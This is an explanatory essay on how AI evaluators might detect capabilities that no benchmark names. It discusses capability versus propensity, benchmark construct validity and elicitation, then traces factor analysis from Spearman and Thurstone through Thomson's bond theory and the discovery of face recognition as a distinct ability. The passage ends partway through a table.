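# How evaluators could detect AI capabilities that no benchmark names

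## What an unnamed capability is

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, learn by predicting text, and they gain many abilities that their developers never set out to teach. Training produces these abilities together, with no list of them, so developers, governments and independent evaluators have to test a model to find out what it can do. Some of these abilities are useful and some are dangerous, and developers can guard only against the dangers they know about.

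Most of this testing relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, built to measure an ability named in advance, such as translation or grade-school mathematics. An unnamed capability is something a model can do that evaluators have no test for and usually no concept of. Such capabilities are probably common. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that most capabilities of interest have no benchmark, because benchmarks take effort to build, and that some may never get a good one. Their examples include novel scientific discovery, which most humans cannot do and understand poorly, and organising one particular person's calendar.

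Evaluators also have no agreed list of capabilities against which to check for gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that no taxonomy of AI capabilities is widely accepted and that policymakers have to work from a patchwork of benchmarks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) warns that evaluators may undercount a model's abilities wherever benchmarks are missing. It lists as an open research question whether some method could discover capabilities automatically by breaking a model's behaviour down into a small set of underlying ones.

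### Capability, performance and propensity

A capability is something a model can do reliably under some achievable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. Reliability matters because even a program that picks words at random will eventually produce a correct answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can mislead too, because it may come from ambiguous wording or from a fault in the software that reads the answers. It defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of test items that share similar conditions, so a single item can't show whether a model has the capability.

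The phrase "some achievable conditions" separates capability from performance, which is what a model did on one test in one setting. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that skill in a badly lit room, though the results there may be poor. Language models are far more sensitive to conditions than a vase expert is, and rewording a question can turn failure into success. Elicitation means finding the prompt, tools or further training that will bring out what a model can do.

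It can be unclear whether elicitation has revealed an ability or taught a new one. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add, and that multiplies once a long prompt explains how to do it using addition. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a very small amount of further training brings out a behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. The distinction may matter less than it seems for judging danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also write the long prompt.

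*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability from a propensity, which is what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference mathematically. A higher level of a capability always improves the chance of success on a test item. That chance is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's level of the capability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how steeply the chance rises as θ passes b, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

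Too much of a propensity can hurt performance, and so can too little. Their example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. The curve for a propensity therefore falls off on both sides. Apart from a scaling factor, it is σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), which is high only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If u goes to infinity, no amount is too much, and the formula becomes the one for a capability.

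Evaluators can easily mistake a propensity for a missing capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. The bias leads it to make poor assignments, although it could make optimal ones where those factors are absent. This mistake is more worrying when the ability is harmful, because a model that never does a dangerous thing in ordinary use may still be able to do it.

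### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

Harding and Sharadin ask what would make a statement of the form "model M can do X" true. They find that practitioners take M to be able to do X if M reliably does X under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. They object that a model may give the right answers while doing something else. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's correct answer is not evidence that it can add. BERT, an early language model from Google, is a less artificial case. It scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but much of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. It did worse on examples researchers wrote to defeat those shortcuts.

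Their own analysis adds a condition. A model M can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across many cases in which the best explanation of its output is that it aims at X. For convenience, they say M is "trying" to do X when that is the best explanation, but their argument doesn't require a model to have intentions.

To check whether an output aims at X, an evaluator makes some changes to the input that should alter the output if it aims at X, and others that should not. If the evaluator changes "23 + 34" to "24 + 34", a model that is adding will answer 58. A model instructed to answer 57 will still answer 57, so the evaluator does not count its answers as attempts at addition and discards them. Rewording the problem as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not affect a model that is adding, but it may well change the answer of a model instructed to pick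 a random number between 50 and 60.

Refusal is the hard case. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly leaves the abilities in place: the model tries less often, but "if it tries, it succeeds" stays true. They point out that clever prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, one would want to say that the ability had gone, yet the conditional might still be true. Harding and Sharadin concede the problem and borrow a repair from the philosophy of human action: there must be some action practically available to the model such that, if it tried that action, it would do X. The word "achievable" in the definition of capability more bluntly rules out such cases, because a model lacks the capability if nobody can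 bring about conditions that produce the behaviour.

In practice, no evaluator can be sure they have tried all the conditions. Anwar and colleagues observe that prompting and further training can reveal an ability but cannot rigorously show that a model lacks that ability.

The evaluator also has to specify the capability X before the check can begin, because X determines which changes to the input matter. The analysis can therefore show whether a model has an ability that someone has already thought of, but evaluators need another way to identify unnamed capabilities.

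### What a benchmark measures

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is the number of answers that exactly match the correct one. Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct, meaning the ability or trait that a test's makers want to measure, as distinct from the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which people can measure directly. Evaluators using GSM8K see only the answers and have to infer the reasoning ability from them.

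The evidence for that inference is often weak. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles defined what their benchmark measured, and that nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The choice of questions can also make scores misleading. If a benchmark's problems come from an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and the score will not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Scores can also be too high because many models may have seen the test questions in training.

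Evaluators can check a construct by comparing benchmarks with each other. Across models, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz. If all three correlate equally strongly, "mathematics" is a poor name for whatever they share. So even an ability that has its own benchmark may be mislabeled.

A score also leaves out most of what happened during the test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts from benchmarks that have become too easy to separate the leading models still contained signals of capability, spread over the beginning, middle and end. In some domains, these signals appeared in the model's reasoning and tool use but not in its messages.

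### Four ways an ability escapes notice

The tests may never call for the ability. Suppose a model can work out who wrote an anonymous complaint by comparing it with the staff's old emails. Its developer tests it on programming, medicine and law. None of those tests contains an anonymous text, so the ability doesn't show up in any score or transcript.

In other cases a test covers the ability but fails to elicit it. A benchmark presents chess positions as grids of letters, and a model gets nearly all of them wrong. When a tester rewrites the same positions in the notation that chess books use and gives the model more time to work, it finds most of the winning moves. Anwar and colleagues explain that evaluators cannot tell from a low score whether a model lacks an ability, misunderstood the request, or had the behaviour suppressed by safety training. The evaluation organisation METR (2025)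 includes state-of-the-art elicitation in an example safety framework based on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so that developers do not underestimate their models.

An ability can also appear in a model's outputs without anyone recognising it. Suppose a clinic uses a model to summarise phone calls. Occasionally a summary ends by suggesting that someone check the caller's memory, and the staff delete the line as padding. Several of these callers are later diagnosed with dementia. The model had been responding to how they searched for words, and the evidence had been in the clinic's files for months. People have also discovered real abilities through outputs, including step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

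Finally, evaluators may know of an ability but misjudge its level. For example, a tax office might test whether a model can find errors in returns, expecting it to catch only the obvious ones. The next version then uncovers a fraud that a team of auditors had missed. The office had already named the ability and had a test for it, but underestimated how well the model would do.

The tax and chess abilities are not strictly unnamed, but they are easy to confuse with unnamed ones because in every case a model does something its evaluators had not believed it could do. The remedies differ. The tax office needs harder tests and better forecasts, and the chess testers need better elicitation. The clinic could find its ability by searching its own records, but the developer of the model that identifies anonymous writers has no such records and won't learn of the ability until someone gives the model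 a new kind of task.

### Signal, concept and confirmation

Detecting an unnamed capability takes three steps. Evaluators first notice a signal, an observation that does not fit what people believed. They then form a concept of the ability behind it. The last step is confirmation, a new test that the concept could fail.

In the clinic, the signal would come when somebody noticed that callers with the odd line in their summaries kept returning with the same diagnosis. That alone would prove little, because the callers may be old and the model may suggest memory checks for anyone who mentions a grandchild. The concept to test is more specific, namely that the model detects trouble in finding words. To confirm it, the clinic would need new calls, because the idea came from the old ones and is bound to fit them. It would remove every mention of age or forgetfulness from the new calls and check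 whether the model still picked out the people who later fell ill. It could also remove the hesitations from some transcripts and see whether the suggestion disappeared. These are Harding and Sharadin's relevant and irrelevant changes, and the clinic can choose them only once it has an X in mind.

Different people may take the three steps, sometimes years apart, and a signal can go unused because nobody has a concept for it. To understand any such discovery, in animals or in AI, we therefore need to know what first signalled the ability, where the concept came from and what confirmed it.

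A search is bottom-up when it starts from data instead of a list of abilities. The data may be test scores, transcripts, everyday outputs or the activity inside a model. METR's example framework allows for this kind of search by including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours. Anwar and colleagues describe two ways of thinking about capabilities that suit it. In the first, capabilities are latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that explain why the scores of many models vary together. Factor analysis, a statistical method from psychology, can extract these variables from a table of scores. In the second, a capability is a computation inside the network that is present whether or not it is active. They also consider defining a capability as a function that the model reproduces over a stated range of inputs. This definition is less useful for finding unknown abilities because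 someone has to specify the function first, but it can help confirm an ability that evaluators already suspect.

No search is entirely bottom-up, because someone has to choose the tests whose scores are analyzed, and the analysis cannot reveal an ability that none of those tests draws on. The factors it does find have no labels. Anwar and colleagues caution that a factor may not correspond to anything people would naturally call a capability, and that trying to interpret it can leave developers with false beliefs about their own model.

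## Mental abilities inferred from test scores

Psychologists faced the problem of unlisted abilities long before anyone tested a language model. By 1904 they had many quick laboratory tests of hearing, eyesight, memory and reaction time, but they disagreed about whether any of these were related to intelligence. At Columbia University, students' scores on such tests had an average correlation of only 0.06 with their course marks, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

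In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman set out to learn which measurements were correlated, and only then to ask what they had in common. He thought his colleagues were working in the wrong order, because they first chose something to study, such as attention or imagination, and then looked for what was related to it.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman tested 123 people in all. The 24 oldest pupils of a village school in Berkshire came one at a time to his house, where they judged which of two notes was higher, which of two grey cards darker and which of two weights heavier. He shrank the differences until a child could get only about eight answers in ten right. He also needed a measure of intelligence, and since nobody agreed on one, he used several. The school ranked the children by repeatedly picking the brightest of those left. The two oldest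 children separately ranked their schoolmates for common sense outside school.

Pairing each of three senses with each of three rankings gives nine correlations. If fine hearing or touch had nothing to do with cleverness, about half should have been negative. All were positive, the smallest 0.25 and the average 0.38.

Spearman got stronger results at a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. There he could use examination marks in four subjects and a ranking for musical talent. He found that music lessons improved the boys' ear for pitch, so he based his main figures on the 22 boys who were taking lessons.

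| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, even the one between mathematics and music. They also follow an order that Spearman called a hierarchy. Classics has the highest correlations with everything else, French comes next, and the numbers shrink almost without exception as one reads to the right or down. From this pattern, he proposed that all these activities draw on a single common function, some more heavily than others, and that each also draws on something specific to itself. He called the common function general intelligence, which psychologists now write as *g*.

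To find out whether the senses and the intelligence rankings drew on the same function, Spearman had to allow for inaccurate measurement, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. In the village, the intelligence rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other, and the three senses averaged 0.25. He divided the correlation of 0.38 between the two groups by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 and got about 1, so the senses seemed to share whatever the intelligence rankings had in common.

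He then tried the method on a case where he knew the answer. A man and a woman each fired several rounds at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated at 0.52 with the woman's. The man's rounds correlated at 0.74 with each other, and the woman's at 0.36. Given these figures, the same formula raised the correlation between the man's hits and the woman's from 0.52 to 1.00, which was correct because both had aimed at the same bands.

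The evidence from the schools was weaker than these results suggest. With 22 boys, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. One of Spearman's corrected correlations for the preparatory school was 1.04. No correlation can exceed 1, so errors in the numbers he used for the correction must have affected the result. Spearman himself wrote that the theory needed much more evidence before anyone could accept it as a general principle.

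### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis generalizes Spearman's reasoning. A researcher gives the same people a set of tests, called a test battery, and rescales the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The researcher then computes the correlation between every pair of tests and puts the results in a table called the correlation matrix.

Suppose that one factor, f, lies behind all the correlations. A person's score on test i is then

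x_i = λ_i f + e_i

where λ_i is the loading, the strength with which the test depends on the factor, and e_i is everything that affects this test and no other, including luck. If f also has a variance of 1, then λ_i² is the share of the test's variance that comes from the factor. Psychologists call this share the communality, and the remainder, 1 − λ_i², the unique variance. The e of one test has nothing to do with the e of another, so two tests can correlate only through f, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

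Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, uses an example with loadings that include 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If tests A, B, C and D have those loadings, their correlations are:

| Pair | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| A and D | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| B and C | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| B and D | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
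| C and D | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

A researcher has only the six correlations and must work backwards to the loadings. The first step is to multiply pairs of correlations that together use each test once. The correlation of A and B times that of C and D is 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024. The correlation of A and C times that of B and D is 0.63 × 0.48, and the correlation of A and D times that of B and C is 0.54 × 0.56, both of which also equal 0.3024. The products agree because each multiplies the same four loadings, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, in a different order.

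Six correlations picked at random would almost never fit this pattern, so data could contradict the single-factor hypothesis. Psychologists call the difference between two of these products a tetrad difference. If one factor explains the whole matrix, every tetrad difference is zero, apart from sampling error. The correlations then determine the loadings. For test A, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is the square root of 0.81, or 0.9.

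### An ability that only one test uses

In this example test D has a unique variance of 0.64, and some of that may be a real ability. Suppose D is a map-reading test, and that it depends partly on a sense of direction, s, which no other test in the battery calls for:

x_D = 0.6 f + 0.5 s + error

The variance of D now consists of 0.36 from the general factor, 0.25 from the sense of direction and 0.39 from error. Its correlation with A is still 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, because A doesn't depend on s, and its correlations with B and C are also unchanged. The correlation matrix would be the same if the sense of direction played no part and the error variance were 0.64. People differ in this ability and it affects their scores, but factor analysis doesn't separate it from error.

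A second test of the same ability makes that ability detectable. Suppose test E asks people to find their way back through a wood and has the same loadings as D, 0.6 on f and 0.5 on s. The correlation between D and E is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.61, whereas the general factor alone would produce 0.36. The general factor alone would also make the correlation of A and B times that of D and E equal to the correlation of A and D times that of B and E. Instead, the first product is 0.72 × 0.61 = 0.44 and the second is 0.54 × 0.48 = 0.26. This is evidence that D and E share something besides f. The researcher would need a third test of the same ability to determine the loadings on s, because two tests give only their product, 0.25.

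Spearman found a case of this kind in his own data when he compared Latin translation and Latin grammar with French prose and French dictation. General intelligence did not fully explain how closely the two tests in each language correlated. He estimated that 26% of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair. He could detect this only because he had two tests in each language. If no test in the battery requires an ability, as happened with face recognition, that ability does not add even to the unique variance.

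### Thurstone's several abilities

The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone thought the question behind Spearman's method was too narrow. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) remarked that real batteries seldom pass the tetrad test. For example, scores on two of the tests may both depend on writing speed or vocabulary. When a battery failed, believers in *g* blamed the tests and removed them, while opponents announced that there was no *g*. Thurstone rejected both conclusions, arguing that a failure showed only that the tests had more than one thing in common, and that one of those things might still be general intelligence.

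He also objected that researchers could easily put together several batteries that each passed the test with a single factor, but a new battery made from a few tests out of each would fail. Each original battery had its own "general" factor, and no statistic could pick out one of them as the real *g*.

Thurstone's remedy was to allow any number of factors. Each test then has a loading on each factor:

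x_i = λ_i1 f_1 + λ_i2 f_2 + … + e_i

The researcher must then decide how many factors to use. With perfect data, the answer is the rank of the correlation matrix (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it) after communalities replace the 1s on its diagonal. In real data, sampling error makes the rank nearly always equal the number of tests, so researchers use the matrix's eigenvalues instead. These measure how much variance each successive factor accounts for, where 1 is the variance of a single test. A popular rule keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1. Another plots the eigenvalues in order of size and keeps the factors before the last big drop. Parallel analysis, a more careful method, keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding ones from random numbers.

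Even when the number of factors is fixed, the correlations between tests don't determine the loadings. Suppose two vocabulary tests load 0.85 on a verbal ability factor and 0 on a numerical ability factor, and two arithmetic tests load 0 and 0.85. The vocabulary tests then correlate 0.85² = 0.72 with each other and 0 with the arithmetic tests. The same four tests can also be described with a general ability factor, on which they all load 0.6, and a second factor for a leaning towards words over numbers, on which the vocabulary tests load 0.6 and the arithmetic tests −0.6. The correlation between the vocabulary tests is still 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the correlation between a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test is still 0.6² − 0.6² = 0. Because both descriptions give the same correlations, no amount of data on these four tests could favour either.

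Psychologists call the move from one such description to another a rotation. Thurstone compared choosing a description to choosing the axes along which a physicist describes a moving particle. He later recommended rotating to what he called simple structure, in which each group of tests loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others. An orthogonal rotation forces the factors to be uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation lets them correlate.

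One of L. L. Thurstone's first large applications of factor analysis was to personality. He gave 1,300 people a list of 60 common adjectives and asked them to underline the ones they might use to describe somebody they knew well. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations among the adjectives. In his best-known study of ability, from 1938, he gave more than fifty tests to 240 college students. From their scores he named about seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory.

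In *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) reanalysed scores from 24 tests that 145 pupils took at an Illinois elementary school around 1937. They found four factors, which they matched to verbal ability, speed with numbers, spatial ability, and memory. Five of the tests had loadings of 0.57 to 0.87 on the verbal factor and no more than 0.20 on any other. People named the factors by looking at what pupils had to do in each group of tests.

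The four factors also had correlations of 0.25 to 0.43 with one another, and Spearman's test can be applied to these. The three products are 0.11, 0.13 and 0.11, so a single, more general factor above the four would explain the correlations quite well. Spearman and Thurstone could therefore both have been right about these pupils. But Thurstone's objection still applies, because adding different tests might have produced a different general factor.

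### Factors and principal components

Researchers often use principal component analysis in place of factor analysis, and many treat the two as the same. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to keep as much of their total variance as possible. It doesn't separate what the tests share from what is unique to each, so the sum also includes measurement error and abilities that only one test measures.

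For the four tests with factor loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first principal component has loadings of about 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73. The loadings rise most for the weakest tests, because those tests have the most unique variance to add. The component accounts for 67% of the total variance, against 57.5% for the factor, but it overstates the correlation between C and D. Multiplying their component loadings gives 0.58, and the actual correlation is 0.42. Components are useful for compressing a large table of scores, but factors are better for explaining why the scores correlate. The two methods give similar answers when the tests have little unique variance.

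### The metal boxes

Nobody knows the true structure of human abilities, so researchers can't check a factor analysis against it. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, therefore tried the method on objects whose structure he knew. In his made-up story, a researcher named Tom Swift knows how to run a factor analysis but has read no geometry, metallurgy or economics. Swift's company receives 63 metal boxes of an unfamiliar kind, and he has to find a short way to classify them.

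Swift's staff take 11 measurements of each box. Five are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six can be calculated from those five, and are volume, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length and internal diagonal length. A correct analysis should therefore find five underlying quantities. Swift's analysis produced three, which together "explained" 90.7% of the variance. He named them compactness, intensity and shortness. Compactness included thickness, width, volume and weight, and intensity combined density and cost per pound.

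When Swift allowed a fourth factor, he got thickness, length, width and the same mixture of density and cost. Armstrong thought this more reasonable, but pointed out that Swift had no theory of boxes and so had no grounds for preferring it. Swift then added nine more properties of the metals, such as hardness, melting point and reflectivity, and got five factors that accounted for almost 90% of the variance. He named them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

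Armstrong concluded that factor analysis could help evaluate a theory stated beforehand, but could easily mislead researchers who hoped to derive a theory from the data. This is a serious concern for bottom-up detection.

Preacher and MacCallum replied that Armstrong had shown only what happens when someone uses the method badly, and they listed six mistakes. Swift had used principal components instead of factors. He had kept only components with eigenvalues above 1, which discarded the fourth. He had forced the components to be uncorrelated, but the boxes' three dimensions were bound to correlate because Armstrong had made every box at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide. (The correlation between thickness and width was 0.60 in 10,000 boxes that Preacher and MacCallum simulated by the same rules.) He had ignored every loading below 0.7, an arbitrary limit. He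 had only one measurement of cost. And several of his measurements, such as volume, come from multiplying the underlying quantities, while factor analysis assumes that factors add.

Armstrong's data were no longer available, so Preacher and MacCallum used a correlation matrix that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker had reconstructed in 1970. They reproduced Swift's three components by making the same choices he had. When they used factor analysis instead, the plot of eigenvalues and the comparison with random numbers both indicated four factors, and an oblique rotation gave a much clearer result. Thickness, width and length each had a loading slightly above 1 on a factor of their own, which is possible when factors correlate, and loadings between -0.12 and 0.12 on the others. Volume and surface area loaded on all three of those factors, and cross-sectional area loaded on width and length, as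 they should.

The fourth factor was still a mixture, with loadings of 1.00 for density, 0.75 for cost per pound and 0.47 for weight. Adding a fifth factor did not separate them, and it had only modest loadings, of 0.2 to 0.4, on volume, weight and the two areas. Preacher and MacCallum explain that cost could not form a common factor because it had only a single measurement. The choice of metals matters too, because gold is both the densest and the most expensive of the nine Armstrong used. Nobody could tell density and cost apart from a set of objects in which they rise together.

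The reply shows that factor analysis, done properly, recovered three real dimensions from measurements that mixed them up, even though the multiplied measurements broke one of its assumptions. But Preacher and MacCallum settled on four factors partly because four were easier to interpret than five, and they knew what the boxes were like. Someone studying unknown abilities doesn't have that knowledge. Swift couldn't have spotted the problem from the 90.7% figure either, because a principal component analysis keeps as much variance as it can whether or not the components correspond to anything real.

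### What a factor is

Even a perfect analysis does not settle what kind of thing the factor is. On one view, it is a hidden common cause. The philosopher Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, describes the method as a clear case of abduction, reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. The method rests on the principle that things that go together should have some shared cause. Spearman's illustration was that two men's fortunes will rise and fall together if both own shares in the same stock. In the four-test example, f corresponds to the stock, so scores on A and B would be uncorrelated among people with the same level of f. On this view, factor analysis covers the steps from signal to concept, and confirmation requires other methods.

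Johnson adds that test scores never fully determine the factor. In his example, four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 determine only about 74% of its variance. (Loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would raise this to 88%.) The rest of the factor can have any distribution, provided it is unrelated to the test scores. People are spread evenly around the average in one version of Johnson's factor, while in another a small group has exceptionally high ability. Both versions fit the test scores equally well, so someone who cares about rare, extreme cases can't rely on the factor to reveal them.

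Thomson doubted that correlations between tests required a common cause. He supposed that the mind contains a very large number of small processes, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap. If each bond counts equally, the correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of bonds the two tests use.

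This theory can reproduce the four-test example exactly. If a mind has 10,000 bonds, and tests A, B, C and D use 8,100, 6,400, 4,900 and 3,600 of them, all picked at random, then A and B should share about 0.81 × 0.64 × 10,000 = 5,184 bonds. Their correlation is this overlap divided by the square root of 8,100 × 6,400, which gives 5,184 ÷ 7,200 = 0.72. For C and D, the same calculation gives 1,764 ÷ 4,200 = 0.42. All six correlations match the example, and the tetrad differences are zero, although the mind contains no general ability. In an early paper, Thomson had already constructed a hierarchy of correlations among ten imaginary tests with no factor common to all of them.

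Real samples would not overlap in exactly the expected numbers. To see how much this matters, Thomson imagined a mind of six bonds and tests that used five, four, three and two of them, and went through every possible overlap. The tetrad differences averaged exactly zero, with a standard deviation (their typical distance from zero) of 0.20. With twelve bonds, and tests that used twice as many, the standard deviation fell to about 0.13. With roughly as many bonds as a brain has connections, it would be tiny. Chance alone would then produce the pattern that Spearman had taken as evidence for *g*. Thomson also concluded, contrary to the usual view, that if a few factors can describe the mind, this suggests it has very little fixed structure, so that a task can draw on almost any combination of its parts.

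Spearman objected that the theory would make all correlations equal and all people equally able. Thomson answered that tests differ in how many bonds they use, and people differ in how many they have. A stronger objection is that some pairs of intelligence tests correlate at about 0.75, which seems to imply that each test uses most of the mind. Thomson replied that such tests sample from a smaller pool, perhaps of the simpler patterns that nerve cells can form. That answer is reasonable, but it partly concedes the point, because psychologists might want to name and study a limited pool that all intelligence tests draw on.

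Spearman and Thomson argued for years. Tredoux (2025) recounts in *A Gaggle of Gs* that Spearman considered Thomson's arguments contrived and disputed his use of chance. According to Tredoux, Thomson accepted factor analysis as a way of describing scores and doubted only the causal claims people built on it.

The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas later proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. A child who reads easily learns more new words, which makes reading easier still. Abilities then become correlated as children develop, even if they were unrelated at the start.

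A simplified version shows how this can imitate a general factor. Each child has four uncorrelated starting strengths with equal variance. The final level of each ability equals its own starting strength plus a tenth of the sum of the other three final levels. Solving the four equations shows that each final level is proportional to eight times the ability's own starting strength plus the other three starting strengths. The correlation between any two abilities is then 18 ÷ 67, or about 0.27. Since all six correlations are equal, so are the three products, and a single factor with a loading of 0.52 on every ability fits perfectly, even though the calculation included no such factor.

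A correlation matrix therefore can't show which of the three explanations is true, however many people take the tests, but an experiment might. Suppose a school gives half its pupils an extra year of arithmetic lessons and their arithmetic improves. If arithmetic and vocabulary correlate only because both depend on a general ability, and the lessons don't change that ability, vocabulary should not improve. Under mutualism, vocabulary should improve in time, along with the other abilities that arithmetic supports. If Thomson was right, scores should rise on whichever tests use the processes the pupils practised, including tests nobody had thought of as arithmetic.

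## Face recognition, an ability that intelligence tests left out

Some people recognise a face they saw once, years ago, while others rely on clothes and haircuts to tell people apart. Psychologists who studied mental abilities paid little attention to this difference for most of the twentieth century, even though they analysed test scores on a large scale. *Human cognitive abilities* (Carroll, 1993) surveyed more than seventy years of factor studies of language, thinking, memory, perception and creativity. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model places general intelligence above nine broad abilities and more than 100 narrow ones. In 2025 researchers were still arguing that it should include face processing.

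### Two tests that psychologists discarded

Psychologists did occasionally test face recognition. In the late 1920s the George Washington Social Intelligence Test included a subtest in which people learned the names of twelve faces, then picked those faces out of a larger group and recalled the names. In a second subtest, people identified the state of mind shown by a facial expression, and four verbal subtests covered other social knowledge and judgment.

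Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama (2014) recount in *Face recognition* how psychologists interpreted the results of a social intelligence test. The face recognition subtest had the weakest correlations with the other five, 0.22 on average, and had little to do with general intelligence. Hunt, the psychologist who reported these results, concluded that recognising faces was a special ability, relatively independent of "brains". Other psychologists took the same results as evidence against the test, because they expected a test of social intelligence to measure one thing and its parts barely correlated. A classic paper on test validity later used the test as an example of an invalid one.

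In 1997, the third edition of the Wechsler Memory Scale, a widely used set of memory tests, added a face subtest. People memorised some faces and then said which faces in a second series they had already seen. Their scores had little relation to their scores on the scale's other verbal and visual tests. Critics objected, and the fourth edition left the subtest out.

Each battery had only one face recognition test, so its low correlations with the other tests could mean either that face recognition is a specific ability or that the test was badly made. Researchers could have told the two apart by comparing several different face recognition tests, but Wilmer and colleagues found that hardly anyone had tried.

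### From patients to a better test

Researchers did follow up the signal from people who could not recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. According to Harvard Magazine's *Scrutinizing facial-recognition ability* (2009), scientists had studied perhaps 100 such people in a century, most of whom had lost the ability through a stroke or head injury. Scientists therefore thought of face recognition as either normal or disordered. Then many people who had been face-blind all their lives came to light through the internet. The psychologist Richard Russell loosely compared their condition to colour blindness, because people may not know they see things differently until they take a test.

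In 1997, the same year as the unsuccessful Wechsler subtest, neuroscientists published their main reports that a brain region, now called the fusiform face area, responds selectively to faces. The result excited them because they look for abilities that can vary independently, whereas test developers saw low correlations as a defect. Evidence from patients and brain scans together gave researchers the concept of a face-recognition mechanism that can fail while the rest of vision works.

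Researchers still needed a good test of face recognition. Duchaine and Nakayama (2006) explain in *The Cambridge Face Memory Test* that people could pass the two standard tests without recognising faces, by using shortcuts of the kind that BERT used. In the Benton test, the face to be matched stays in view, so people can compare features one at a time. Many scored in the normal range even when they could see only the eyebrows and hairline. The Warrington test used photographs that included hair and clothing. One man with prosopagnosia scored normally on it and said that he was recognising photographs, not faces.

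Duchaine and Nakayama edited the hair and blemishes out of their photographs. People study six men's faces, each from three angles for three seconds per view. They then answer 72 questions by picking the face they studied from a set of three. The first 18 questions repeat the original photographs, the next 30 change the angle or lighting, and the last 24 add visual noise as well. Someone who guessed throughout would average 24 correct answers.

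Fifty young adults averaged 57.9. Another 20 took the test with every face upside down, which leaves the features intact but disrupts recognition of faces far more than of most other objects. They averaged 42.1. Eight people with prosopagnosia averaged 36.5 with the faces upright. Six of the eight scored more than two standard deviations below the normal average, a common cut-off for impairment. The Warrington test picked out only three of them and the Benton test two.

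One of the two people the new test missed scored 53. When the experimenter asked how he had done so well, he said he had tried to lust after the faces instead of memorising them, because he believed he processed attractive faces differently. Duchaine and Nakayama concluded that nobody should diagnose prosopagnosia from a single test.

Later studies compared the Cambridge test with other measures. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. The figures below come from the review by Wilmer and colleagues.

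| Compared with the Cambridge Face Memory Test | People | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
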